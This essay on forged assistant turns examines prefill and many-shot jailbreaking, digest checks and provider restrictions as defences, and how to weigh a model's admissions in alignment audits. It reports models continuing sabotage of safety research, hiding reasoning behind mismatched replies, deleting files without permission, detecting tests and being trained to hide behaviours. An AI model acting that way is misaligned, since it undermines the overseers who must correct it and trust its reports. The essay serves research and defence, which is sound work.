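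The 2025 study weakens the second premise. The fine-tuned model stopped learning insults from its history but still learned the even-and-odd rule, so at least some harmful learning can be suppressed separately. The result also differs from Arora and colleagues' finding that Llama's original instruction tuning made unwanted behavior rarer at the start but no harder to learn.

A result in the 2024 study hints at the same thing. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless replies, the slope for harmless answers fell to zero while the slope for harmful ones persisted, probably because the model had nothing left to learn from the examples. A defender wants the opposite, but the result shows that the two slopes can change independently.

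Results from an 8-billion-parameter model with histories of up to 48 exchanges are enough to show that the second premise isn't a strict law, but not that the separation will hold over thousands of exchanges or in a large model, where examples often have a stronger effect. A line that is flat from 2 to 48 exchanges may turn downward later. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this, though they note that the slope in the 2024 experiments stayed constant into the hundreds of exchanges. They also suggest that training on longer histories might fix the problem if it arose.

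Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't restore the second premise, because it concerns whether a long enough prompt exists, not what trade-offs a defense involves. It also assumes that each additional sentence of bad text adds evidence. Training that brought the slope to zero at all lengths would make that assumption false.

The identical-transcript argument sets a different limit. A model that ignores a forged history must also ignore a genuine one with the same text. For harmful requests, this is not a problem, because a model that really has helped with a hundred dangerous requests should still refuse the next one, and it can do so without detecting forgery. It is a problem for ordinary commitments, such as a price the assistant quoted or a preference it stated. Users want a model to stand by these when they are genuine, but the model may be unable to tell from the text alone whether they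 are. When it can't, the protection has to come from outside the model.

### Fingerprints for the stored record

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, studied how software can detect changes to a stored conversation. Their basic method has four steps and uses a digest, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a text.

1. After each turn, the software computes the digest of the whole conversation.
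2. It stores the digest separately from the conversation.
3. Before the next reply, it computes the digest again from the history it is about to send to the model.
4. If the two digests differ, it discards the history and restores the last clean copy.

Changing even one character of a text changes its digest, and with a secure hash function it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same digest. The method therefore detects any change to the stored text and never flags an unchanged history.

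The researchers built this into what they call a coverage theorem. It classifies attacks by the part of the system that an attacker must be able to change:

- **The stored history.** The digest check catches every unauthorized change and raises no false alarms.
- **Outside content, such as retrieved documents.** A check of where each item came from catches those with a missing or false record of origin, again without false alarms.
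- **Instructions in the current message.** No check outside the model can catch every hostile instruction without also flagging some legitimate ones. The researchers offer an informal argument for this, not a proof.

The theorem covers attacks that depend on a single change. A second theorem shows that checking each piece of a conversation separately is not enough to stop attacks that combine several pieces.

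Much of this follows from the definitions, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows why a defense that works perfectly on stored histories may do nothing about documents or instructions. A single overall score for a defense can therefore mislead.

In the tests, the software caught all 126 altered histories in sessions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It raised no alarms in 600 clean sessions, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since it compares bytes without using the model. Two more elaborate versions did equally well. One signs every change, and the other records digests in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.

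Four older defenses designed against prompt injection, such as marking off untrusted text or repeating the original instructions, caught only 10% of altered histories. They also flagged 35% to 50% of clean sessions, although these rates are imprecise because each method was tested on 20 sessions.

Catching the alterations changed the models' behavior very little. The table shows how often the models adopted a false premise when the attack replaced an earlier statement and when it replaced earlier reasoning.

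| Model | Altered part | No defense | With digest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Statement | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reasoning | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Statement | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Reasoning | 5.6% | 4.7% |

Even without the check, these models rarely adopted a false premise when the history contained only one, so the check had few cases to prevent. The software restored the clean history every time, so the remaining cases must have had another cause, such as the wording of the current question or ordinary error. A test with hundreds of forged exchanges would better show how much harm the check can prevent.

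Replies also took a median of 12% longer on Gemini and 14% longer on GLM, missing the researchers' target of less than 5%. Computing a digest takes microseconds, while the delays ranged from about half a second to more than three seconds, so most of the extra time probably had another cause.

#### What the digest cannot establish

A matching digest shows that the history is the one the system stored. It doesn't show that the contents are true or rule out changes by people who have permission to make them. Giovanny and colleagues also assume that the software that keeps the digests is trustworthy.

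This last assumption determines who benefits. The method suits a business whose website accepts a chat history from the visitor's browser, as eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined do, because the business controls the software and wants protection from its visitors. In many-shot jailbreaking through a developer interface, the attacker is usually the customer who runs the software, so a check under that customer's control protects nobody else, and only the model's provider can verify the chat history.

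The check also can't distinguish a harmless edit from an attack. If a support worker corrects a typo in a stored reply, the digest no longer matches. Signing each change works better for such users because the system can accept an authorized edit and record who made it.

### Checks by the provider

Providers have begun to restrict changes to the conversation history, though mostly for reasons unrelated to forged turns. The strictest example is Anthropic's check on hidden reasoning, which covers changes to the system prompt, the tools and earlier messages.

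Since November 9, 2026, this has applied to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. A mismatch produces an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed.

The check protects only the part of a conversation that precedes a piece of reasoning, and developers can still write assistant turns by hand.

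This defense creates extra work mainly for developers who revise conversations as they go. Anthropic names three common practices that may need adjustment: summarizing old turns to save space, inserting reminders from the system, and changing the available tools partway through. It offers its own ways to summarize turns and change tools without triggering the error. Removing the reasoning lets an edited conversation continue but can greatly increase how much text the model has to generate, so the company recommends it only as a temporary measure.

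Importing conversations has also become harder. On several models, reasoning works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, so if a developer moves a transcript to an unlinked account, only the messages go through. Anthropic therefore advises developers to add to a conversation but never rewrite it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, gives its customers similar advice.

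The provider can also store the conversation on its own servers. OpenAI already offers this, and on November 2, 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version called message threads, in which each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic presents it as a way to make requests smaller and replies faster. Storing the thread also gives the caller fewer chances to alter old turns, but storage alone can't establish who wrote the messages the caller supplied at the start. Anthropic's threads also expire five minutes after their last request, so a developer who wants to resume a conversation the next day still needs a separate copy.

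#### Withdrawing prefill

Anthropic has also stopped accepting prefills on its newer models. This doesn't prevent forged turns, but it removes a related method that worked even more often on Claude Opus 4.5 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Developers lost a useful tool in the process. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from before the change, recommended prefills for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Software that relied on them stopped working. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user estimated that more than 70% of requests to that model through Google's coding tool Antigravity were failing. The post included an error message about the model not supporting prefill, so the restriction can affect people who never chose to use the feature.

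### Marking who wrote what

Training gives a model little reason to suspect text under the assistant tag, but developers may write that text themselves. The model can therefore use the tag to interpret a message, but not to verify who wrote it.

A provider could mark hand-written turns as imported, so that a forged record would no longer be identical to a genuine one. Developers could still correct typos, supply sample replies and move conversations between models, and the model could follow through on commitments from genuine turns while treating those from imported turns with more caution.

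It is uncertain whether a model would use the mark well. Ackerman and Panickssery tested a similar idea by adding one pattern to a model's internal activity for user text and another for assistant text, so that the model could tell them apart regardless of the visible labels. Without further training, the patterns either had no effect on the attack or disrupted both the attack and normal processing. Fine-tuning the model with the patterns in place did not reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

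After being taught what the patterns meant, the model could tell perfectly which words were marked as the assistant's, but this did not help it refuse after a forged history. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that detecting a forged turn and resisting it are largely separate abilities. For marks of authorship to work as a defense, the model would probably also need training in how to respond to them.

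## What a statement made after forged turns is evidence of

Researchers who forge turns know which ones are forged, but they still have to interpret the model's reply. Suppose they write a conversation in which the assistant repeatedly admits to pursuing goals that it hides from its developers, then ask the model whether it has such goals. If it says yes, it may have them, or another admission may be the most likely continuation of the conversation.

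### Admissions

The evidential worth of a statement can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Let G mean that the model has hidden goals, A that it admits to having them, and *x* the history in its context. The ratio is

P(A | G, *x*) / P(A | not G, *x*)

By Bayes' rule, an admission multiplies the odds of G by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the admission shouldn't change anyone's estimate of those odds, however dramatic it sounds. The forged turns matter only through their effect on the two probabilities. They aren't evidence themselves, because the researchers would have written them whatever the model's goals were.

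Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 5% chance that the model has hidden goals, which is odds of 1 to 19. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| History | Admits, if it has hidden goals | Admits, if it has none | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forged turns | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 61% |
| Many forged admissions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 5.3% |

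A model's admissions of hidden goals lose almost all their value as evidence when they follow forged turns. The forged turns more than triple the chance that a model with hidden goals will admit to them, but they make a false admission 90 times as likely.

The content of a confession can be evidence even when nearly every model confesses to something. Suppose the forged turns mention a secret without saying what it is. If models with a secret loyalty to a certain country name that loyalty 40% of the time, and other models name it 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 8. If the prior probability that a model has this loyalty is 5%, it rises to about 30% once the model names it. This works only if the forged turns never mention the loyalty.

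### Denials

If the model always either admits or denies, the probability of a denial is 1 minus that of an admission. Without forged turns, the ratio for a denial is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so a denial lowers the belief that the model has hidden goals from 5% to 3.6%. The fall is small because a model with hidden goals would usually deny them too.

After many forged admissions, the ratio is 0.05/0.10 and belief falls to 2.6%. A denial is therefore slightly stronger evidence here than in an ordinary conversation, because it contradicts the forged history. For the same reason, a denial would be weak evidence after many forged denials, and an admission would be strong evidence.

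How much evidential value shifts from admissions to denials depends on how the forged history affects models with hidden goals and models without them. In the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, forged turns add to the log odds of a behavior. Suppose a history adds the same amount whether or not the model has hidden goals, and the starting probabilities are again 0.30 and 0.01.

| Added to the log odds | Admits, with hidden goals | Admits, without | Belief after an admission | Belief after a denial |
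|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 61% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 5.4% | 0.1% |

On this assumption, the forged turns make an admission weaker evidence and a denial stronger evidence. In the first example, with 0.95 and 0.90, both answers are nearly worthless as evidence because the forged turns also make the two kinds of model more alike. No published experiment appears to have measured which of these happens in practice.

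A denial could even be evidence of hidden goals. A model with hidden goals might look more closely for signs of forgery, or might deny having such goals as a policy. If such a model denied them 20% of the time after forged admissions, and a model without hidden goals did so 10% of the time, a denial would double the odds of hidden goals.

### Why researchers forge turns anyway

Researchers forge turns mainly because the behavior they worry about is too rare to observe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research without forging any turns. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 each acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the users and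 tools. Some tasks, such as helping to make the model's own replacement less inclined to preserve itself, gave the model a possible reason for sabotage.

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some conversations, but all those that people reviewed were false positives. Because every model scored zero, the test can't show which is the most dangerous. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. When the models could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36% of cases that it might be in a test, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

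Forged turns let researchers write the beginning of the sabotage themselves and see what the model does next.

### Trajectories that have already gone wrong

Wang and colleagues built such a test from the 500 synthetic transcripts they also used to study authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the software revised them until they passed. The researchers cut each transcript just before a late message containing evidence of misconduct. The tested model then wrote one continuation, with the earlier assistant turns presented as its own. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the new reply continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

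| Model | Did not continue the misconduct | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | under 10% or not stated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58% | under 10% or not stated |

Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct most often, in 48% of cases, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues call these replies confessions, although the model never did what it confesses to. Such a reply shows that the model recognized bad conduct and reported it, but it isn't an admission of hidden goals.

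External testers ran a similar evaluation on Claude Mythos Preview before its release in 2026, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and risks. The testers placed the model in the middle of research that an assistant had already begun to compromise in small ways. An early version of the model actively continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The testers saw no attempts by Mythos Preview to compromise research when an assistant had not already begun doing so.

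The testers also compared the models' reasoning with their visible replies. When Mythos Preview continued the attempt, its reasoning and reply didn't match 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers took this as a sign of covert behavior. The percentages for the older models rest on the few cases in which they continued. If a transcript already showed an assistant concealing its reasons, a model could also produce a mismatch by imitating it.

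Anthropic said it was disappointed with these results but described the problem as fairly narrow. The testers noted that a model would have to start compromising research before it met such a situation in real use. That is true of a model working alone, but agents also take over unfinished work from other agents. The test is directly relevant to those cases because it measures whether a model that inherits a compromised project repairs it or makes it worse, and using that result doesn't require inferring anything about hidden goals.

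Results from later models also suggest that continuing forged misconduct is different from starting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 continues misaligned actions in supplied text more readily than other recent Claude models, in both Anthropic's tests and UK AISI's. But it didn't compromise safety research when UK AISI started it with no earlier misconduct in its history. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is less prone than Sonnet 4.6 to risky behavior on its own initiative, but slightly more susceptible to prefills.

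### How to misread a continuation

A model that continues misconduct may only be completing a pattern, because the forged turns already supply the aim, the method and the tone. The method alone can make a large difference. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play an automated trader that had received an inside tip. Some prompts gave the trader a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that tactic raised the preference for concealing the tip by 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. This experiment put the tactic in the system prompt, but forged turns also supply tactics, by example.

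A model that refuses to continue may have recognized the forgery. Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons for the better scores of newer models:

- a stronger tendency to return to good behavior, which is what the test is meant to measure
- a better ability to see that the earlier actions were wrong
- a better ability to detect forged turns
- a better ability to detect a test

They doubt the second reason explains everything, because small new models can outperform larger old ones. The last two reasons are more troubling, because a model could score well for either one and still behave badly when the record is genuine and the stakes are real.

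Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would find it hard to pass consistently, because it would have to tell its own misconduct from forged misconduct, never confess to its own, and reliably object to the forged kind. This would be difficult for a model that detects forgeries only erratically. But a misaligned model might pass more easily if the forged misconduct served a goal other than its own. A model that secretly favored a political party, for example, would have no reason to continue stealing weights for somebody else, and could object sincerely.

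Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Mythos Preview mentioned being tested, without being asked, in 2.2% of the continuation runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 0.5%. But when the testers asked the models to tell real use from everyday tasks recreated with the same transcript-generation method, Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time. Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether models act on the distinction when they don't express it.

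#### Restarting real transcripts

One remedy is to start from real misconduct. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next action. Each model therefore continued some of its own sessions and some of the other model's, a comparison that isn't possible with synthetic transcripts.

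Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both kinds of session, but how much less depended heavily on which model had produced the session. The rates of destructive action stayed below 50%, even though every session had originally led to a destructive act. So the original act was often an unlikely choice, and researchers who saw only that one run would have misjudged what the model usually does.

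Selecting sessions in this way biases the comparison against the models whose mistakes supplied them, as Anthropic acknowledges. A new model that behaves equally badly, but in different situations, would look better than those models. The method is also limited to misconduct that models have committed, so it can't replace forged transcripts of the rarest and most serious misconduct.

### Prefilling as an auditing tool

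Auditors look for hidden behavior without knowing in advance what it is. In Anthropic's automated audits, one model investigates another and can write the system prompt, simulate users and tools, and insert assistant turns, which are forged turns in the sense used here. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations on Mythos Preview. It scores how badly the tested model behaves after harmful inserted turns, and calls this "full-turn prefill susceptibility". The score measures how the model responds to manipulation, and Anthropic reports it separately from misbehavior the model initiates itself.

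To test an auditing tool, researchers need models whose hidden behaviors they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 such models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Because the models often confessed when asked directly, the researchers also trained them not to confess, even when a prefill began the confession.

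An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behavior. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary chat alone. Letting the agent write its own prefills made no real difference. When a second model generated many varied prefills and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 51.6%.

Two other methods did slightly better when a second model varied the inputs in the same way. The best, at 58.0%, had the tested model continue raw text without role tags. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it. For models trained on example conversations, the gains were modest and largely vanished after the stronger form of secrecy training.

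These results support using prefills to generate leads. We can't use them to judge how much to believe a confession, because the success rate measures only how often the agent found a behavior that was there. Wrong guesses didn't lower the rate as long as one of the ten was right. A model with no secret can also finish a sentence that begins "My hidden behavior is", and auditors need to know how often it would do so and what it would say.

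An auditor can avoid much of this problem by using the confession as a hint about what to test, not as evidence. If a model says under a prefill that it secretly favors a country, the auditor can start a new conversation, ask for neutral advice on a dispute involving that country, and check whether the advice favors it.

### The secret that didn't exist

An admission can be false in a more basic way if it describes a mental act that never took place. Shkolnikov tested this with a guessing game. Gemma and Qwen were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The software, not the model, wrote "DONE" and the answers to several yes/no questions about the choice. The software then asked the model which option it had chosen.

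The models' answers were spread over the ten options, although the conversation up to that question was identical in every run. As in the identical-transcript argument, the model's internal state was therefore identical too, so it couldn't have contained option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. The difference arose only when the software sampled the answer. When asked at several points in the same game, the models gave different answers, which Luo and colleagues had earlier interpreted as a drifting belief.

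Next, Shkolnikov added a choice to the system prompt, with a line such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared, so they could stick to a secret choice once they had been given one. In another version, the software sampled a choice from the model and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers favored that choice in about 99% of cases.

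The models' explanations also followed the conversation history. When asked to explain a choice that appeared in the conversation, a model gave reasons for that choice. If the prompt supplied a reason with the choice, the model repeated it. A plausible explanation is therefore no evidence that the reasoning it describes happened.

Interviews about forged misconduct have the same problem. If a forged turn shows the assistant deleting a log file and researchers ask why, the model may answer that it was afraid of being shut down. That fear can't have caused the deletion, because the model didn't delete the file. The answer may still show which motives the model associates with such an act.

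The guessing game is an imperfect analogy for a hidden goal. The game's secret was supposed to arise within one conversation, whereas training could build a hidden goal into the weights, making it present in every conversation. The models in the game also could not write private reasoning before "DONE". A reasoning model could write down a number in its private reasoning, and the choice would be real for as long as the software kept that reasoning in the context.

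The sampling step can also mislead researchers about what a model would usually say. Shkolnikov asked the same two models yes/no questions about an equipment log included in the prompt. Where the sampling settings made a false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models assigned the true answer a higher probability in most of the situations tested. Researchers should repeat the question or, where they can, read the probabilities directly, because a single admission might be a rare sample from a model that nearly always denies.

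### Controls that restore some evidential worth

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for an admission or a refusal.

| Control | Explanation that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A neutral history of the same length and tone | Any long or emotional conversation would have produced the admission |
| Different numbers of forged turns | There were so many forged turns that any model would have admitted |
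| Forged denials as well as forged admissions | The model agrees with whatever position the assistant has taken |
| The same statements credited to another speaker | The subject prompted the admission, whoever was speaking |
| A fresh conversation | The model is reporting or continuing the forged record |
| Separate questions about authorship | The model refused because it recognized the forgery |

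The neutral history and the history containing the admissions should come from the same writer. If the neutral history uses the model's own replies and another model writes the admissions, the two histories will differ in style as well as content, and some models react to style.

Varying the number of forged turns is most useful as a control when there is a second model for comparison. If hidden goals make admissions more likely from the start, a model with hidden goals should need fewer forged turns than a similar model without them to reach its crossover point, where an admission becomes as likely as a denial. A single test with 200 forged turns would hide that difference. A low crossover point doesn't prove that a model has hidden goals, because ordinary differences in training could also cause it.

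One control is to forge turns in both directions. Wang and colleagues did this in their preference experiments. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess from each inserted text alone which side it favored, and discarded the text if the guess was wrong. Without such a check, a forged turn might fail to affect a model simply because it took no clear position. In tests for hidden goals, an admission that a model makes after a history of forged denials can't be a copy of that history.

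One version of the guessing game told the model that another player had made the secret choice and that the model would only relay the answers. A forged history of admissions could likewise credit the statements to a different AI system. The prompt should describe the two systems as equally reliable. If the model admits to hidden goals equally often whether the earlier statements are credited to it or to the other system, its admission doesn't depend on the forged words being presented as its own.

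Researchers can ask the model again in a new conversation without the forged turns, so those turns can't cause an admission there. If the model makes the same admission, it carries the usual weight of an admission as evidence. If the model doesn't, researchers learn little, because a model with hidden goals would usually deny them anyway. Giving the model a task in which it could act on the goal is then a better test than asking again.

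Researchers should use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model who wrote the earlier turns, because its answer to one question can influence its answer to the next. Shkolnikov saved the model's internal state and restored it before every question. Researchers without access to the model's internals can instead resend the same history with a different final message. All researchers should also ask the question about genuine histories, to count how often the model wrongly reports a forgery, and should allow for models that react to a forgery without reporting it.

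To estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which none of these controls provides, researchers need models with known goals and similar models without them. The 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues could serve as the first group and the original Llama model as the second. Researchers could give both groups the same forged admissions and count how often each model names a particular behavior. The resulting ratio would apply most directly to those models, since a goal that researchers install on purpose may be easier or harder to elicit than one that arises unintentionally during training.
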